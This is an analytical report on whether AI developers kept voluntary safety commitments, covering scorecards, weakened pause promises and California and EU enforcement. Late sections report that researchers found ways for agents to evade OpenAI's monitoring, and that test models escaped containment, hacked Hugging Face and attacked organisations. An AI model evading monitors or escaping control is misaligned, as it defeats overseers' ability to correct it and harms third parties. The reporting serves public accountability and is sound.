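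Governments have since addressed the subject individually, and have mostly let companies set the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define risk levels that are "measurable". California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. The closest thing to a government threshold is the classified test the United States uses to decide whether its voluntary framework covers a model. The test measures cyber abilities, the danger that the ministers in Seoul left out, and other governments cannot adopt its threshold because they are not allowed to see it.

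## Whether companies have kept their safety promises

It is easy to see whether a company has published a safety framework but much harder to check whether it does what it promised, because most of the testing and nearly all of the decisions happen in private. Researchers have looked for public evidence that companies kept their promises, graded how the promises are worded, and tracked changes to them. OpenAI and Anthropic usually do best in these assessments, but many of their promises are too vague to check, and both have loosened what they said they would do if a model looked too dangerous.

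### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

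Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the White House text. They considered only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. A company scored 1 for each indicator its documents showed it had met and 0 for each of the others. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

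Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such content and mostly got full marks by default |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
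| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they share non-public information with government |
| Test models by red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
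| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% | No company had published evidence on most of the indicators except Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and possibly Palantir |

The last commitment has two averages because Wang and colleagues give Palantir 0% in their summary and 100% in their detailed results. Both averages are poor, and the commitment concerns one of the more serious dangers, since a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards.

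### What a zero means

A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its weights. It could have locked-down servers and a team watching for disloyal staff, but score zero because it had not described them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies have a decent reason to withhold details, because a full account of their defences would help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to score 67%, so companies do not need to withhold everything.

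A score of 1 can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They had little choice, because the White House text lists "protecting children" among the companies' commitments but gives no standard for it.

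The companies had also promised different things. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. By September the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Some of the 16 companies mostly use other companies' models and have few model weights of their own to protect.

This evidence cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because Wang and colleagues have no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The researchers think this is more likely because the first group's business already suited the commitments than because signing early made companies more careful, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. The six highest scorers were the six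 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They are large developers with many staff to write reports, and would probably have scored well without a pledge.

The researchers recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it without signing. Companies would find the second question awkward to answer honestly, but only they know the answer.

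### How much the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, graded the promises in the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit, as the frameworks stood in 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. For each criterion, they used a checklist to score a framework from 0%, if it does not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

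The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

| Area | Example of what earns marks | Median | Best of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | A way of finding dangers that nobody has listed yet | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | A stated maximum risk, and measurable thresholds tied to it | 17% | 39% |
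| Treating risks | Safeguards chosen in advance, with evidence that they are enough | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | A senior risk officer, independent audits, oversight by the board | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42 came next with 24%, then Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%, and Cohere was last with 8%.

SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. The 54% is more useful, because it means that a typical company could triple its score by copying promises its competitors have already made. For example, G42 promises yearly external audits, and Naver gives final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. Companies could adopt these practices quickly, since banks have long had risk committees and auditors. They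 could not as quickly start measuring how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, because nobody yet knows how to do that well.

Some of the strongest promises come from companies well behind the frontier, which may find them easier to make. Naver, for example, is unlikely to have to halt a model that rivals the best American ones. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place should be treated with some caution.

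The bigger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. A company that made detailed promises and ignored them would still score well, and a low score doesn't show that a company is careless. They also checked whether a framework contained a threshold, but could not judge whether the threshold was low enough to catch anything. Their work therefore provides little evidence about whether companies kept their promises, though it helps explain why that question is so hard to answer.

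### A threshold that nobody outside can check

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Such a model could make every other danger arrive before anyone is prepared for it. The second version of the framework, from February 2025, set the threshold at the ability to substantially accelerate AI progress compared with 2020–2024, for example by doubling its pace. Stelling and colleagues report that the third version, from later that year, changed the comparison to "historical rates" and left out the doubling.

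Suppose a new model helps Google's researchers make progress 2.3 times as fast as in 2020–2024, but only 1.3 times as fast as in the past two years. Under the older wording, an outsider who saw the figures could say that the model had passed the example threshold Google gave. Under the newer wording, Google can compare with the past two years and decide that an increase of 30%, or 50%, is not "substantial". No figure would clearly show that the model had crossed the threshold, so nobody could show that Google had broken its promise.

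OpenAI's threshold for the same danger is much clearer. A model reaches it if OpenAI can make an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. People could still disagree about whether two improvements are equally large, and only OpenAI has the data, but an auditor with access to it would know what to look for.

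Most thresholds are closer to Google's. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds, and they often wrote of "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. No company states a limit on how often its safeguards may fail, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them.

Companies can argue for keeping commitments vague because a number chosen too early may measure the wrong thing, and the company then has to obey a bad rule or be seen to break a promise. In 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones kept changing. It now has to argue that a model is well short of a threshold. This approach makes sense if someone independent judges the argument.

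### Late and missing safety reports

Some lapses are visible from outside the companies. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues. Grok 4 also scored above the thresholds for cyberattack tests in xAI's draft framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August.

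Google's lapse drew more political attention. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later with only a brief passage on safety. A fuller report followed on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They complained about the delay and about Google not saying whether any government had tested the model. They asked it to set a timetable for future reports.

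Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, rigorously check its models. It added that the institute had received this model only after its release. In April a Google executive had given a different explanation, saying that the March version was experimental and that a model card would come with the full launch. But by then Google had offered that version to all users of its free service.

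The parliamentarians had a stronger case that Google had violated the spirit of the Seoul commitments than that it had broken their exact terms. The companies promised openness about their risk assessments but set no deadline for reporting on each model, and they agreed to outside tests only "as appropriate". Google could therefore publish its report five weeks late and still say that it had kept its word. Because of the delay, early users could not consult the report about the model's hacking abilities before using it.

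Anthropic has reported some lapses of its own. Anthropic (2026), a log of changes to its policy, records that in October 2024 the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. The company judged the added risk to be minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. That reason is plausible and a three-day delay is trivial, but the change also shows how easily a company can extend a deadline it has missed.

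### The promises to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. This is a serious charge, because pausing was the central promise of the Seoul commitments. The texts of the developers' frameworks support the charge to different degrees.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if its models outpace its safeguards (2023) | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors (2026) |
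| Google DeepMind | It "would" put a model on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready (2024) | Its response "may" include a hold; later, it may also weigh a model's added risk against competitors' models (both 2025) |
| OpenAI | Continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards is "high" or lower (2023) | Halt development at the "critical" level, but allow weaker safeguards if others have already released comparable risks (2025) |
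| Meta | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk of a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe (2025) | A new framework (2026), which the institute's reviewers judged weaker on pausing |

OpenAI's change is the smallest of the first three. The company still says it will halt development at the highest level of danger. Under its own rules, it may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. These are real limits, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

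Google's promise was never very strong, since even in 2024 the company could choose other precautions over a hold. It became weaker when Google changed "would" to "may". Meta's original promise also had a large gap, since a model would not "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if a competitor had already released one that could help with it. In its main findings, the institute says that Meta has "backslided" but does not compare the old and new wording, so this charge is harder to assess than the others.

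The four companies have mostly given up the promise to stop regardless of what anyone else does. They still describe tests and safeguards, and none says that it will release a model it knows to be unsafe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further than the companies' texts do. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

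### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's promise was the best known. The first version of its policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In 2024 the company repeated that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

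Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update the policy has had. Anthropic divided its safety measures into those it plans to take whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry, and said of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three promises that depend on competitors:

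| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
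| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic later clarified that this means progress in AI's overall capabilities, and that doubling its researchers' output would not be enough to meet the definition.

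The table leaves out what may be the most likely kind of race, one in which a single reckless company releases Anthropic from any duty to delay. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all a few months from a highly capable model, and one of the competitors has almost no safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise does not apply. The reckless competitor cannot make a strong safety argument, so the second does not apply either. Under the third, Anthropic may have to improve a safeguard but does not have to wait.

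The change is smaller than some headlines suggested. Stelling and colleagues point out that the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, argues that Anthropic had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the old policy required a pause by default and treated competition as a reason for an exception, whereas Anthropic now promises to delay only if the competition allows it.

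In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations outside the table. This gives some indication of Anthropic's intentions but does not commit it to pausing.

The new policy also contains promises that outsiders can check more easily than those in the old one. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine it. The reviewer publishes its own opinion, which may criticise Anthropic. The company says it will maintain or improve its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons, whatever its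 competitors do. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve any risk report in which competitors' models are a major part of the case for going ahead.

### Is it pointless to pause alone?

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses its place at the frontier, where it can study the most advanced models and influence policy. On this view, pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The Frontier Model Forum has made the related argument that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

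The argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and really are less careful. If Anthropic paused for six months and a reckless company released an equally dangerous model during that time, the pause would have prevented little. The argument is weaker if competitors speed up because Anthropic is competing with them, or if an expensive pause by a leading company would persuade governments that the danger is real. A company also has a strong financial interest in concluding that the world is safer if it carries on.

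This reasoning creates a further problem when several companies use it. Once one company lowers its safeguards, the others can lower theirs without adding much risk relative to the new baseline. Each step may look reasonable, but all the companies end up with weaker protection than any of them wanted. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's approval rule may slow it, but neither company can prevent it alone.

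Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Critics can reasonably reply that Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but he credits it for admitting this openly rather than quietly breaking them later. Stelling and colleagues also praise the long public explanation. Google and xAI had changed their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

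### How far to trust the index

The Future of Life Institute's study has a wider scope than the others. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six subjects, from tests of dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, and the institute averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI had 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and Mistral 0.33.

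The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether a company's grade fell because of its conduct or because a new reviewer joined the panel. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the institute has to assume they are telling the truth. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.

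In 2026 the institute also started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. The institute's projects include a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Russell, who is on the panel, has said he wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), which no AI company could provide today.

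Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models is partly right. The reviewers consider whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which a developer can hardly do once anyone can download the weights. But this is one indicator among many. Mistral also got an F for governance and another for having no safety framework, and it could have improved both grades without closing its models.

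None of this much affects the finding about pause promises, because readers can compare the texts themselves. The grades are better treated as the informed opinion of seven worried experts, but the grades may still have some influence. The institute hopes to pressure companies through their reputations, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside them. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and xAI, which had always answered before, did not reply this time.

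### Examiners inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI said that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

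This partly solves the problem that Wang and colleagues met. An on-site examiner can see whether a company protects its model weights, even if the company has good reasons not to describe the protection publicly. Examiners could also look at how staff use a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had completed some outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, so harm could have occurred inside the company before that testing was complete.

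Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, have already had such access, and spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (a form of training by trial and reward) when the work began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is better evidence of an effect than any of the scorecards provide, because outsiders found a fault and the company changed its practice.

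The comparison with banks overstates the examiners' power, however. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR and the others are there because the companies invited them. They can report that a company is about to release a dangerous model but cannot stop it. They also cannot make a vague promise precise, so an examiner at a company with a threshold like Google's could read every internal document and still not know what counts as "substantial". The companies that have shown the least evidence of keeping their promises have not announced similar arrangements.

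### The proposals for shared limits

Companies that will not stop alone could agree to slow down together. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option of a slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute noted that this support was heavily conditional. It applied only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The companies' leaders had not said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

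Their proposals became more specific in the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control.

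On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. According to The Next Web, they proposed setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

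A shared limit of this kind would address Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone. A number would also be much easier to check than "substantially accelerating", but it has to measure the right thing. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to work together. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that a company could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

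So by early December the leading companies had not agreed on what to measure, let alone on a limit. An agreement would also need their competitors to take part. If Chinese developers, xAI or Mistral stayed out and came close to the frontier, each company in the agreement would have a reason to leave, the same one Anthropic gave in February for not stopping alone.

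## How voluntary safety frameworks became legal duties

The best defence of the companies' voluntary promises is that legislators later made some of them compulsory. In 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American law of its kind, and the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Under both, developers produce a document much like the safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. But there is little evidence that the AI summits led to either, and enforcement has barely begun.

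### What the two texts require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. By setting these thresholds, California went further than the ministers in Seoul, who never settled how much harm counts as severe. The thresholds only determine which risks a framework must cover, and do not limit how much risk a company may take.

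The European duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly. The safety chapter of the code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

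| | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 20 companies that chose to sign | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Publishing a framework | Yes, by February 2025 | Yes, with a review every year | Full text goes to the regulator; the public may get a summary |
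| Thresholds | Company sets them and promises to stop if it cannot stay below them | Company describes how it defines and assesses them | Company defines measurable levels of risk and decides in advance which are acceptable |
| Following the framework | Promised | Legal duty | Signatories agree to carry it out |
| Reporting incidents | No specific promise | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
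| Outside review | "As appropriate" | Company discloses how far it used outsiders, but need not use any | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 does not require companies to make the central promise of Seoul, to stop developing a model whose risks they cannot control. A company that breaks such a promise violates the law only if the promise is in its own framework. The EU code is much closer to the Seoul text. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict or withhold it. The European Commission can disagree with a company's judgment, and under the Act it can order the company to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market.

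California is stricter than the EU about publication. Mistral signed the EU code, but by June 2026 it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. If Mistral has a model powerful enough for the EU rules to apply, it must give the Commission's AI Office a framework, but the public may never see it. SB 53 also covers some matters that the Seoul commitments left out. Large developers must send the state a regular summary of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

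Large companies face much higher maximum fines in Europe than in California. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer just above that line could be fined up to about 3% of its sales in Europe and about 0.2% per violation in California. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, the European maximum is $600 million, while California's is still $1 million per violation.

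New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. As bills, both covered only large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, but SB 53 as passed also places some lighter duties on smaller ones. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows a fine of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

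### Did the summits lead to these laws?

SB 53 originated mostly in California politics. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced an earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. That bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the model down. Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow the group's report.

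The legislature's papers support this account. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 16 July, traces the bill to the veto and the experts' report. It describes even the requirement most like the Seoul commitments, that companies include thresholds in their frameworks, as an amendment based on the experts' recommendations. The enacted law requires companies to describe how they use international standards but does not mention a summit or a pledge.

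The one clear trace of Bletchley is in the July analysis, where the committee's staff quoted the International AI Safety Report on the evidence dilemma to answer critics who thought regulation was premature. The report therefore helped make the case for a law, though the rules themselves came from elsewhere.

Voluntary frameworks, as distinct from summits, clearly influenced the law. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Because companies had adopted the practice by choice, it was hard to argue that it was impossible. Having frameworks also gave some companies a reason to want a law, since it would make their competitors bear the same cost. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed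 it or asked for changes.

The Seoul commitments may have contributed, because more companies published frameworks around their deadline, which made it easier for legislators to describe the practice as normal. But the early frameworks and SB 1047 did not depend on them, so California would probably have passed something like SB 53 anyway, perhaps against more resistance.

The EU wrote its legal duties before the Seoul summit, so Seoul cannot have been their source. The European Parliament proposed rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT in June 2023, before any of the summits. Negotiators settled the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models that December, and EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened.

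The Seoul commitments are more likely to have influenced the code, because drafting began four months after Seoul and the Act called for the drafters to take international approaches into account. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. The code's promise to go ahead only if risks are acceptable looks much like the one made in Seoul. But the drafters could also have taken it directly from Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, and we can't tell which source they used from shared people and similar wording.

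### Does the law reward weak frameworks?

One drawback of requiring companies to follow their own frameworks is that stricter frameworks are easier to violate. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier, promises to repeat its tests for biological weapons every three months, while Osier promises to test "when appropriate". If both go five months without testing, Larkfield has probably broken the law and Osier probably hasn't. Larkfield's lawyers might then advise it to make its commitment equally vague.

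SB 53 offers little protection against this. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, but according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September 2025, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. By then legislators had also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns.

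An early dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul tracker, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the relevant wording ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, replied in effect that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. He said SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not say whether it would investigate.

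A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This may be sensible, since it lets the company try stricter rules without risking a fine for each mistake, but California may be unable to enforce the promises people know best.

Still, the law makes weak frameworks more visible. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can no longer drop a safeguard without explanation, as Google and xAI had done. It also may not make materially false statements about how it follows the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators can then see which companies promise little and raise the minimum for all of them.

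It is too early to say whether SB 53 has weakened any framework. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, but it gave competition as the reason, and other companies had loosened theirs before the law existed. Weakening is less of a concern in Europe, where the code sets out what a framework must contain and the Commission can find one inadequate, provided it is willing to use its powers.

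### The first European inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers. That summer the EU delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems by 16 months but did not delay the general-purpose rules, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

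The first cases arose from tests that went wrong. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

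On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies. The Commission had therefore not accused either company of breaking the Act, and the report of planned investigations relied on unnamed sources.

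Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption, which generally covers research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers argue that both companies' tests fall within the exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around it by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

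The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and these models certainly reached the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Commission's case is helped by its guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, well before release.

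A broad exemption would leave a serious gap, because developers often test models with their safeguards off, when the models are most dangerous. But a narrow one could let the Commission supervise ordinary experiments, which the legislators wanted to protect. The Commission's position seems stronger if it limits its case to tests that harmed outsiders. That would leave most research alone, though a court may still find that the exemption doesn't make that distinction.

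### California's case against OpenAI

The same incident exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. The break-in at Hugging Face met none of these tests, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI made the break-in public though SB 53 did not require it to.

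The draft that the Assembly committee examined in July 2025 might have covered it, because a loss of control also counted there if it caused "damage to rights in money or property". Legislators removed those words before the final vote. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener now regards the gap as a mistake.

The break-in seems to have moved OpenAI further towards regulation than any summit pledge has moved a company. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom against a "patchwork of state rules". A year later, after the break-in, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. In September it backed a bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national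 regulation*. OpenAI has also written that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about all this. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

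No court has ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI accepts the basic facts of the break-in. In an August report, it acknowledged that experimental models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

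The number of other incidents is less certain. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Even if both figures are right, they do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Those reports and safeguards are relevant to whether OpenAI responded well, but they do not answer the charge that its earlier statements were misleading.

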